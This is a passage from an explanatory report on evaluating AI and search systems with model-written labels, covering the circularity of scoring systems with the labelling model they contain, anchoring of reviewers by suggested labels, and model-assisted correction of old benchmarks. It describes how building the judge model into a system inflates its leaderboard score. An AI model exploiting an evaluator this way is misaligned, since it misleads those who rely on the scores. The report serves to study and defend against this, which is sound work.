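Among the top 60, the share of reversed pairs rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 on nDCG under UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

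The inflated scores are the strongest part of this result. UMBRELA's leniency explains some of the gap, since the original top 60 scored between about 0.55 and 0.85 under its labels and between about 0.45 and 0.75 under people's, a difference of roughly 0.1. But the gap for the twelve re-ranked systems is at least 0.23. The rest comes from using the same grades both to rank the documents and to score the ranking. Dietz and colleagues compare this to defining the relevant documents as the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and then concluding that BM25 is perfect.

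The figures for the leading systems are weaker evidence. Tau among the top 20 was already low at 0.51 and fell only to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there has some other cause. The −0.40 for the top five comes from ten pairs, of which seven were reversed. Shuffling five systems at random gives a result at least that bad 24% of the time. The model labels gave no useful information about the order of those five systems, but this result doesn't show that model labels rank the best systems backwards.

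The simulation is extreme in that its systems reused the exact answer key, whereas real systems would run a similar model and get slightly different grades. It is also mild in one respect, because every system adopted UMBRELA and so none gained an advantage by being the only one to use it. A leaderboard where only some systems share the labelling model's errors could be less fair than this one.

### Evidence from other collections

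Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for a wider bias towards search systems that use any language model. They took 97 queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluations and the first 100 passages that BM25 returned for each. Seven rankers based on language models reordered those passages, and a "perfect" ranker sorted them by their human grades. Under human labels for 2019, the perfect ranker scored 0.89, short of a perfect score because BM25 had missed some good passages, and the best model-based ranker scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the perfect ranker scored 0.86 and the seven model-based rankers scored from 0.88 to 0.95. All seven also beat the perfect ranker on the 2020 queries.

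Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias. However, the perfect ranker was bound to win under human labels because it copies the assessors' grades, including their mistakes and personal interpretations, just as the re-ranked systems in the simulation copied UMBRELA's. The experiment shows that the rankers and the judge shared something that the assessors did not, but not how much of it was wrong. All the models were Google's, so the experiment can't show whether the effect also occurs when the ranker and judge come from different companies. The effect doesn't seem to depend on writing style, because Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no higher grades to passages that another Gemini model had rewritten.

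Their data also show how much tau depends on which systems are ranked. On the 2020 queries, Gemini 1.5 Pro's ranking of the perfect ranker and five deliberately damaged versions of it had a tau of 0.87 with the human ranking. When they added BM25 and the model-based rankers, tau fell to 0.14.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested circularity across model families by using eight re-rankers from three families both as search components and as judges. Each judge rated its own re-ranker highest, then others from its family, then the rest. Each judge's preference for its own re-ranker is almost automatic, since a ranker that sorts passages by its own scores will put the passages it considers relevant at the top. The preference for the same family is more informative, as is the finding that, even across families, re-rankers that don't write out their reasoning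 rated each other above those that do. All eight had trained on the same collection of search data, which may be part of the reason.

Models from different companies can also share a general tendency to be too lenient. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had small models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba label passages as relevant or not. The models wrongly labelled 19–45% of all passages relevant and 2–11% irrelevant. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a maintainer can't find the errors by looking for low confidence.

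The best evidence for model labels comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who built a test of search in Brazilian legal documents. Four experts judged the results for 46 queries, and three models did the same with two prompts each. When 15 search systems were ranked by nDCG@10, the models' rankings had a tau of 0.81–0.92 with the ranking from the experts' averaged grades. The individual experts' rankings had a tau of 0.54–0.94 with that same ranking, though the two lowest had skipped many documents. For precision and recall, which ignore the order of the first ten results, no model reached 0.9. None of the 15 systems contained a labelling model, and eight were versions of BM25. The results therefore support using model labels where there is little circularity, but don't show how well they work where there is more.

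#### Significance tests

Researchers also use labels to decide whether one system's lead is statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due only to which topics were chosen. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) tested every pair of systems from five years of TREC for significance. Among the pairs that did not differ significantly under human labels, 54–94% did under GPT-4's labels, depending on the year and the measure.

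Part of the reason was that GPT-4 had labelled many more topics, and a larger sample can detect smaller differences. With equal numbers of topics, the range fell to 36–72%. These are high false-positive rates if the human result is right, but the two sets of labels covered different topics. Otero and colleagues also had no second set of human labels to show how often people would disagree in the same way. And some pairs without a significant difference under human labels may differ by too little to detect with 50 topics. Model labels still pose a practical risk because they are cheap enough to collect for thousands of topics. More topics reduce random error but not bias, so a small lead caused by bias can become highly significant.

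### A circularity test for any evaluation

The TREC case suggests a procedure for any evaluation that uses model-written labels. It requires a held-out set of human labels that covers every system's outputs on a random sample of the items.

1. Score every system under both sets of labels, on the same items. Compute tau, and list the systems that move furthest. The list matters because tau hardly registers a single exploit: one run that jumps 23 places among 77, as uwc1 did, changes it by less than 0.02.
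2. Repeat the comparison for the leading systems alone, chosen by the human labels. Resample the items many times to see how much tau varies, as Fernandes and colleagues did with their queries. If two people labelled each item, also compare the rankings that their labels produce.
3. Build a probe, which is a copy of an existing system with the labelling model added. A search system can re-rank its results with the labelling model. A classifier can use the labelling model's answer whenever it is unsure of its own. A chatbot can write several answers and submit the one that the labelling model prefers.
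4. Score the probe and the original system under both sets of labels. The excess gain is the probe's improvement under model labels minus its improvement under human labels. If the probe returns anything that people haven't labelled, such as new passages, have them label it first, without telling them where it came from.
5. Label the items again with a model from another family, and recalculate the excess gain of the same probe.

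Suppose a classifier of abusive comments scores 82% under both human and model labels. Adding the labelling model to the classifier raises its score to 85% under human labels and 92% under model labels. The real improvement is 3 points, but the gain under model labels is 10, so the excess gain is 7 points. The comparison uses gains instead of scores because a lenient labelling model may raise every system's score, which is a separate problem from circularity.

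The maintainer should decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. A sensible limit for the excess gain is the smallest lead the evaluation is supposed to detect. If people cite a 2-point lead on the classifier's leaderboard as progress, an excess gain of 7 points is a clear failure, because a developer could get more than three times that lead without any matching improvement. The evaluation also fails if two leading systems differ significantly under human labels and differ significantly in the opposite direction under model labels, or if tau among the leaders is clearly lower than it is between two people. If the sample is too small to tell, the result is inconclusive and the maintainer needs more human labels.

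Repeating the test with a second labelling model shows how far the problem extends. If the excess gain disappears, the second model can score systems that contain the first, as long as none also contain the second. Dietz and colleagues therefore suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, but warn that overlapping training data may still transfer the bias. If the excess gain remains, the two models probably share errors, and a maintainer would need human labels to compare systems that contain either model. A small excess gain under both models is reassuring only because human labels were used to measure it.

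By this standard, UMBRELA's labels failed at TREC 2024 as a replacement for human ones. The twelve best-scoring re-ranked systems were within 0.04 of each other under human labels, while re-ranking had inflated their scores under UMBRELA's labels by about 0.15 beyond the usual leniency. The labels did well at the easier task of separating strong systems from weak ones when few systems contained a labelling model. A developer could reasonably use them to discard poor variants before paying for human judgements, which is also the role Balog and colleagues recommend for model judges.

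A pass will not last indefinitely either. Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that validating a judge on old systems encourages people to adopt it, and that developers then build it into new systems, for which the validation no longer holds. They can also build in the usual safeguards, such as varied prompts or panels of several models. Dietz is predicting where the field is heading, not reporting a measurement, but the TREC simulation shows that adding a useful component can easily inflate a system's score. Dietz concludes that each round of evaluation needs fresh human labels on current systems. For a maintainer, that means repeating the test whenever developers start using the labelling model, or a close relative, in a new way.

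## What happens when people approve a model's suggested labels

Human labels are expensive, so many projects have a model suggest a label for each item and ask people to approve or change it. The projects then describe the labels as "human-reviewed" or "human-verified". Such a label is weaker evidence than one a person wrote unaided, because seeing a suggested answer tends to shift people's own answers toward it, an effect called anchoring.

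A moderator given the comment "Nobody asked you, clown" and an empty form has to decide whether the comment is abusive. If the form already contains "not abusive", the moderator only has to decide whether that answer is wrong enough to change. Either answer is defensible for a borderline comment, so the moderator will often leave the model's suggestion in place. The approved label is therefore evidence only that the moderator did not object to it, and the same moderator might have reached a different conclusion from the guidelines when labeling blind.

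The harm from showing reviewers a suggested label depends on the kind of label. A reviewer can check a suggested medicine dose against the leaflet, but a suggestion that an answer feels dismissive may change the reviewer's reaction, which is what the evaluators want to record.

Linguists have long built collections of grammatically labelled sentences by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that works out a sentence's structure. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found that people's corrected labels stayed too close to the parser's output. These labels were worse than ones people produced from scratch, and they made parsers look more accurate than they were.

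### An experiment with suggested themes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how language models' suggestions affected 410 crowd workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations and ticked every theme that applied. One dataset had 200 excerpts from New York discussions of COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes, and the other had 200 excerpts from Boston conversations before the 2021 mayoral election, with 41 possible themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

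A control group saw no suggestions. Other workers saw a model's themes in one of three ways: a line of "suggested tags" under the excerpt, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlighted answers on the form itself. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions for all three on the New York excerpts. The researchers repeated the plain tag line with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts.

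The table shows what share of GPT-4's themes for the New York excerpts the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three forms.

| Votes needed out of five | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using F1. For a single theme, the formula is:

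F1 = 2 × (excerpts where both chose the theme) / (excerpts where the model chose it + excerpts where people chose it)

F1 is 1 if the model and the people pick the theme for exactly the same excerpts, and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose GPT-4 picks a theme for 30 excerpts and unaided workers pick it for 21, with 12 in common. F1 is then 24 / 51, or 0.47. If workers who have seen GPT-4's suggestions pick it for 33, with 25 in common, F1 is 50 / 63, or 0.79.

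GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 themes was 0.47 with labels from unaided workers and 0.79 with labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions. Each model's answers were identical in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from the change in the reference labels. The largest increase was on a theme about health education by community organisations, where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

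Reference labels that lean towards one model may also favour others. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels and 0.44 against labels from unaided people. Llama would therefore probably also have scored higher against labels that GPT-4 had influenced, though the experiment didn't test this.

Suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the speakers. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of three personal motivations. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied data for second. A health department could draw different conclusions about what persuades people from the two sets of labels.

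Workers took longer when they had suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions, 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's, partly because those with suggestions also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on hidden comprehension questions.

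None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have identified themes that they missed. But even if the assisted labels were better, 0.79 would not be a fair measure of GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 had helped produce the labels it was scored against. Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowd workers may be easier to sway than specialists, and note that they deliberately chose an ambiguous task. The models they used, from 2023 and 2024, are far less capable than current ones.

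### Why agreement rises

Reviewers who have seen the same suggestions will agree with each other more often, whether or not the labels have improved. Projects still often defend reviewed labels by reporting this agreement.

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Now suppose they all see suggestions from the same model, and each person copies the suggestion half the time, at random.

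| | No suggestions | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 76% | 80.5% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 85.7% | 95.8% |

With the weaker model, agreement rises but the majority vote becomes less accurate, because copying turns some scattered mistakes into mistakes that several people share. With the stronger model, agreement and accuracy both rise. A rise in agreement therefore doesn't show whether accuracy improved. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies reporting high-quality labels from this kind of review have often measured quality by agreement.

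### A project that dropped blind labelling

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), the model DeepSeek-V3 labelled 10,000 Polish texts for 24 qualities, such as joyful, ironic or offensive. The researchers trained smaller models on the labels and asked two people to check a sample.

On the first 40 texts, the annotators saw the model's labels and changed any they disagreed with. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70–80% of the time. They then tried labelling without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

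The small fall is only mildly reassuring, because Langner and colleagues don't report its size and a trial with two annotators could easily miss a moderate effect. Their final figures, on a measure with the same formula as F1, were 0.79 between the two annotators and 0.82 and 0.80 between each annotator and the model. People might agree with a model more than with each other because it labels the texts well or because its suggestions anchor them. Anchoring produces this pattern in the example with the 80% model, where each annotator matches the suggestions 84% of the time and another annotator only 76%.

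Labels made without seeing the model's suggestions could have shown which explanation was right. Labelling all 160 texts this way would have taken the annotators as much extra time as reviewing another 80 texts with the suggestions shown, and labelling half of them would have taken half that time.

### Experts and factual tasks

Suggestions save time on some tasks. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a small trial of a tool for annotating opinions in text, suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that having people verify a model's labels cut annotation time by about 65%.

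The most reassuring result on anchoring comes from *Digital Registrar*, in which two pathologists corrected a model's drafts of structured records taken from cancer reports, and later redid 196 cases without the drafts. Their kappa changed by an average of only 0.015 and did not change at all in 72 of 93 comparisons. The pathologists could check each entry against the written report, which probably helped. But they had already seen these cases with the drafts, so some of the drafts' influence may have remained.

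Expertise gave much less protection in a study of 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary work.

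Evidence from two randomised trials in clinical practice is also mixed, though neither tested labelling. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable change in doctors' notes when the doctors had a model's assessment of the patient. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, cites a trial in which doctors followed a language model's wrong advice.

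Trained annotators may resist poor suggestions. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) had five of them correct a program's labels for the situations that words evoke, such as buying or moving. The corrected labels were more varied than those the annotators produced from scratch on other sentences, whereas anchoring usually makes labels less varied. But the program did poorly on its own, so the annotators had many suggestions to disagree with.

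People can miss errors in suggested labels even when the task is factual. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures supposedly extracted by AI from company reports. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labelling rules. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it couldn't measure anchoring. The low catch rate for rule-based errors is still concerning, because a good labelling model rarely swaps digits and its remaining errors are more likely to involve the rules.

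Participants in that study also reported fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. A project also can't rely on reviewers to stop the worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervising an algorithm adjusted 64% of predictions with smaller errors and 60% of predictions with large ones.

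### Asking for the human answer first

The simplest safeguard is to record a person's answer before showing them the model's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of the three cases, a fictional AI system contradicted the evidence. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the system's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

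The benefit of judging first largely disappeared when people could revise their answers after seeing the system's verdict. Only 43% of them gave the right final answer. A project that uses this design therefore has to store the original answer and treat the revised one as a separate label, anchored to the system's verdict.

Counting approvals would also have understated the problem. Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the wrong verdict, but another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, even though the evidence clearly pointed to high or low.

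Discarding the revised answers loses the benefit of good advice. When the system was right, 63% of the people who saw its answer first judged both remaining cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it. Storing both answers lets an expert settle the differences later. Collecting both takes annotators the full time of blind labelling, plus a second look at each item.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) reviewed only some of the labels a second time. Their dataset for the language-learning company Duolingo records what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as whether they are a parent or a vegetarian. One annotator per language labelled the sentences before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and the model, along with a random sample, and kept the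 annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

The random sample is important because reviewing only the disagreements misses every error that the annotator and the model share. With yes-or-no labels, such a review can also change the annotator's labels only to match the model's. GPT-4o had some influence on the blind labels too, since it had helped Gao and colleagues develop the guidelines.

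### Hiding some of the suggestions

A project that can't label everything blind can hide the model's suggestions on a random share of items and measure how much seeing them raises reviewers' agreement with the model. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 comments, and the form hides the model's answer on a random 200 of them. If the reviewers match the model on 88% of the comments where they saw its answer and 78% of those where they didn't, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, give or take about 6.

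Blind labelling took 50% longer for Langner and colleagues. At that rate, hiding a tenth of the suggestions adds only 5% to the total time. The 200 blind labels can also serve as a held-out human set.

This design measures the problem without removing it from the other 1,800 labels. It also doesn't show whether the suggestions' influence made those labels better or worse. Finding that out requires an expert to review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer is the model's. Reviewers may also pick up the model's habits from the suggestions they do see, so it is safer to give the blind items to different people. Schroeder and colleagues put each worker in only one group for this purpose.

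### Showing evidence or competing answers

A model can help people with factual questions without telling them its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers use help from an AI fact-checker to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

Showing workers only the AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69% to 73%. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, but did not change significantly on those it had judged incorrectly. When workers also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better when it was right but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

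This kind of help requires a system that can find good evidence, and the benefit may not last. Once the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the system's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Another option is to show two conflicting answers so that the reviewer has to choose between them, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does for historical documents. Jain and colleagues similarly showed arguments for both verdicts, which avoided over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate. Showing two answers also requires generating a second one for each item, and if the answers come from two models that make the same mistake, the reviewer sees no conflict.

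### People write the criteria and the model matches text

Blind labelling also has problems. Dietz argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that giving a long answer a single score is hard, and that people tire and their standards drift. In Dietz's prototype tool, experts instead decide what a good answer should contain, and a model only looks for that content.

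1. An expert reads several systems' answers to a question, in random order and without the systems' names. In Dietz's example, about demand for avocados, the expert highlights a passage on criminal groups in Mexico and adds a short note.
2. The model rewrites the note as a question that can be checked against any answer, such as how demand for avocados has contributed to crime. The expert can edit the wording.
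3. The expert marks the criterion as something an answer must have, should have or avoid.
4. The tool shows which passages the model would count as matches, so the expert can adjust wording that is too broad or too narrow.
5. The model checks every system's answer against all the criteria, and the expert inspects the matches and the resulting ranking.

The model never suggests criteria, so the expert has none to anchor on. Most of the expert's work comes at the start, and checking another system takes little work. Dietz reports no user study, but *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) offers related evidence from labelling guidelines. Having experts check a model's proposed revisions improved labelling accuracy little or not at all compared with letting the model revise the guidelines alone. Accuracy improved most when experts labelled examples and explained their reasons, which took each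 expert about three hours.

Dietz's method still relies on a model for the matching, and that model may match a point more readily when a related system has phrased it. People therefore need to check a random sample of its matches and non-matches for each system. The criteria also come from existing systems' answers, so a later system may get no credit for a good point that is missing from the criteria. Because the tool lets experts reweight the criteria after seeing the ranking, a project should settle the weights before anyone learns which system is which.

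The method works best where experts can list what a good answer contains, and it can't replace people's own reactions.

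## Correcting an old dataset without giving a model the last word

Old human labels contain mistakes, and leaving them uncorrected can distort a ranking as badly as correcting them carelessly. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, are invalid. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that revising the set moved the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

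Keeping only the items that current models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of wrong labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to a later human relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are wrong. Where all 66 of Guo's main classifiers disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong on 61% of the images and right on nearly four in ten.

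Correcting a dataset doesn't always change the results much. ImageNet-Hard is one of these harder tests, and 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models on those images against the relabelled classes, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1 point and none of the top ten moved more than two places. A maintainer can't know in advance whether correction will make much difference.

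### Models flag, experts decide

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers use models to pick out suspect ones. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues tried this on samples of 160 items from each of four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. GPT-4 and PaLM2, an older Google model, labelled every item using four prompts, and the researchers averaged the results into one answer with a confidence level.

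Where that answer contradicted the old label, two of the researchers acted as experts and labelled the item separately, without seeing the old label or the models' answer. They then discussed any disagreement. All other items kept their old labels.

| Dataset | Texts | Disputed labels, out of 160 | Old label wrong | Wrong, as a share of all 160 | Wrong, as a share of disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
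| MNBM | news summaries | 63 | 27 | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | chatbot replies | 55 | 34 | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | claims about Wikipedia passages | 28 | 13 | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | reworded sentences | 36 | 10 | 6.2% | 28% |

The study's headline range of "6% to 21%", from the fifth column, is the share of sampled items whose old label the experts judged wrong. One caption in the paper instead describes it as the share of label errors that models detect. That share is unknown because nobody rechecked the undisputed labels, which also means the true error rates in these samples could be higher than 6–21%.

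Across the four datasets, the experts agreed with the models on 84 disputed labels and with the old label on 98. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have added more errors than it removed overall, and only BEGIN would have improved. However, when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed old labels were wrong. Maintainers can therefore use confidence to decide which items experts should see first.

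Nahum and colleagues then rescored nine models on the corrected labels using ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. GPT-4's score rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which is the relative increase the study reports as "up to 15%". The other six language models' scores rose by 12–15%. Two smaller models that had been trained on the datasets' old labels scored lower than before, and one dropped from second place to eighth. Both had probably learned some of the old labels' errors.

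GPT-4 and PaLM2, which did the flagging, rose the most places in the ranking. Because the experts reviewed only disputed yes-or-no labels, every correction changed a label to match the two models' combined answer. This doesn't explain the whole rise, since the experts worked blind and five language models that weren't used for flagging gained nearly as much. But where GPT-4 and PaLM2 had agreed with a wrong label, it wasn't reviewed, and their wrong answers still counted as correct.

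Cheaper reviewers would not have been reliable enough. The researchers also had crowd workers label 400 of the items and rejected nearly half of the submitted work as careless. Agreement among the remaining answers was still close to chance, with a kappa of 0.07.

### What overwriting by majority would have done

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, shows how often a majority of models can be wrong. The researchers ran ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key.

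GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions by searching official vulnerability databases, technical standards and vendors' advisories.

| Verdict on the old label | Questions | Effect of overwriting it with the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the majority was right | 238 | corrects an error |
| Right | 653 | creates an error |
| Wrong, and so was the majority | 16 | swaps one error for another |
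| Uncertain | 91 | unknown |

Overwriting labels with the models' majority answer would have damaged nearly three labels for each one it corrected. Even if all 91 uncertain labels had been wrong and the majority right about each, it would have damaged more labels than it corrected. The models' average score would still have risen, because their own answers would have become the answer key.

Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were mistakes and two couldn't be settled from the cited evidence. This is good support for the overall pattern, although GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten tested models. The checked questions were chosen because they were disputed, so the 23.8% of their labels that proved wrong is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. Most of the flags (795) came from one benchmark, AthenaBench, so the proportions could be quite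 different on other benchmarks.

Some of the "wrong" labels are clear mistakes. For an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, the key gives a total length of 60 bytes instead of 52. Others are closer to expert judgement. For one software flaw, the key matches the severity rating by the US National Vulnerability Database, but another US agency rated it differently. GPT-5.4 chose the second rating because the flaw's description mentions only a denial of service. That may well be the better reading, but a maintainer should record it as a choice between two authorities.

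### A clinical benchmark with model-written labels

An old dataset may contain labels from an older model. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note, and scripts turned them into reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the benchmark's 1,047 test labels in three stages.

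1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, audited each label alongside the values and rules behind it. At least four of five runs found a problem with 279 labels, or 26.6%.
2. The same model recalculated every answer from the note and the question alone. It could also reply that the question had no answer. The runs agreed closely enough to give 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 said that the score couldn't be calculated.
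3. Three physicians recalculated 50 answers drawn from those where the two sets of labels differed most. They generally saw neither label, and one physician handled each case.

The physicians' answers matched the new labels on 37 of the 50 items and the original labels on 10, so both labels were wrong on at least three items. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible value. In another, a script counted one part of a coma score twice.

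Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. That figure counts disputed labels, few of which a physician has confirmed. If the original label were right in a fifth of all disputes, as it was among the 50, the share would be about 22%. The true share could also be higher, because the 160 items on which the runs disagreed may be the hardest.

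Four leading models from early 2026 scored 62.5–69.4% on the original labels and 16–23 points higher on the revised ones. But Gemini wrote most of the revised labels, so part of that gain could come from errors it shares with the tested models. The researchers acknowledge that running one model five times doesn't remove this risk, because all five runs may misread a scoring rule in the same way. The physicians saw only disputed items, so their labels can't show how many errors GPT-4 and Gemini had in common.

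A training experiment gives better evidence that the new labels are an improvement. The researchers trained two copies of a small model in the same way, except that one was rewarded for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Towards the end of training, the copy trained on the new labels agreed with the physicians 51.9% of the time, against 38.4% for the other. The comparison isn't circular, because both copies were scored against the physicians' answers. However, the gap is larger than it would be on typical items, because the 50 items used were the most disputed.

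### Audits of whole benchmarks

Models can also look for problems other than wrong labels. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of flagged major problems was highest in safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%, and lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%.

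These figures include vague instructions, missing software, tests that reject valid solutions and false alarms, so they are not rates of wrong labels. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. The audit also misses problems. An audit using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of the 21 separate faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had fixed on their own.

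Still, models find faults that careful people overlook. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to validate over several rounds. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one used to produce the reference answer. On a second benchmark, the combined findings of five models matched 83.3% of the 24 issues that experts had found independently. Auditing that benchmark's 50 tasks cost less than $15.

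Maintainers can also flag items without having a model judge them. Truong and colleagues look for questions that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones, which is unusual when the answer key is right. Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions, depending on the benchmark. The method needs only a record of which models got which questions right, so maintainers can rerun it as stronger models take the test, as Land points out about a similar method. But it misses wrong labels that strong models agree with.

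People should confirm that a task flagged in an audit is faulty before anyone removes it. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that increase is surely legitimate, because nobody can solve a broken task. But if every flagged task is deleted, the auditing model's flags determine which items count, and Tang and Qu's grammar tests became easier when they deleted the items that a model had flagged.

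### Errors that nobody disputes

Even when experts fairly review every item where a model's label differs from the old key, the corrected key still favours that model. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, each with two possible labels. The old key is wrong on 80 items and the model on 100, including 8 that both get wrong. They agree on 836 items, and are right on 828 of those and wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 164, where the key is wrong on 72 and the model on 92.

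| Answer key | Wrong labels in the key | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Old human labels | 80 | 83.6% |
| Model's labels replace all the old ones | 100 | 100% |
| Experts settle the 164 disputed items | 8 | 90.8% |
| Every label correct | 0 | 90.0% |

Replacing the answer key with the model's labels gives the model a perfect score and leaves the dataset with more errors than before. By contrast, expert review removes 72 of the 80 errors and brings the model's score to within a point of its true accuracy.

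The 8 remaining errors all raise the model's score, because an error survived only where the model agreed with the wrong label. They also lower the score of any system that gets those items right. Suppose a second system is wrong on 95 items, none of them among the 8. Its true accuracy is 90.5%, half a point higher than the model's, but it scores 89.7% on the corrected key, 1.1 points below the model.

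Chance alone would again produce eight shared errors, but there can be many more if the model has trained on the dataset. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) explains that a speech recogniser fitted too closely to a benchmark will reproduce the benchmark's faulty transcripts instead of the words in the recording. With 40 shared errors, the model in the example would score 94.0% after the experts had settled every dispute, which is 4 points too high.

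ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, provides more evidence of hidden errors. Two model judges found wrong labels on 4.0% of the images that Guo sampled, while one person labelling blind found them on 10% (margin of error 5% to 16%). That person could also be wrong, but the judges seem to have missed most of the errors.

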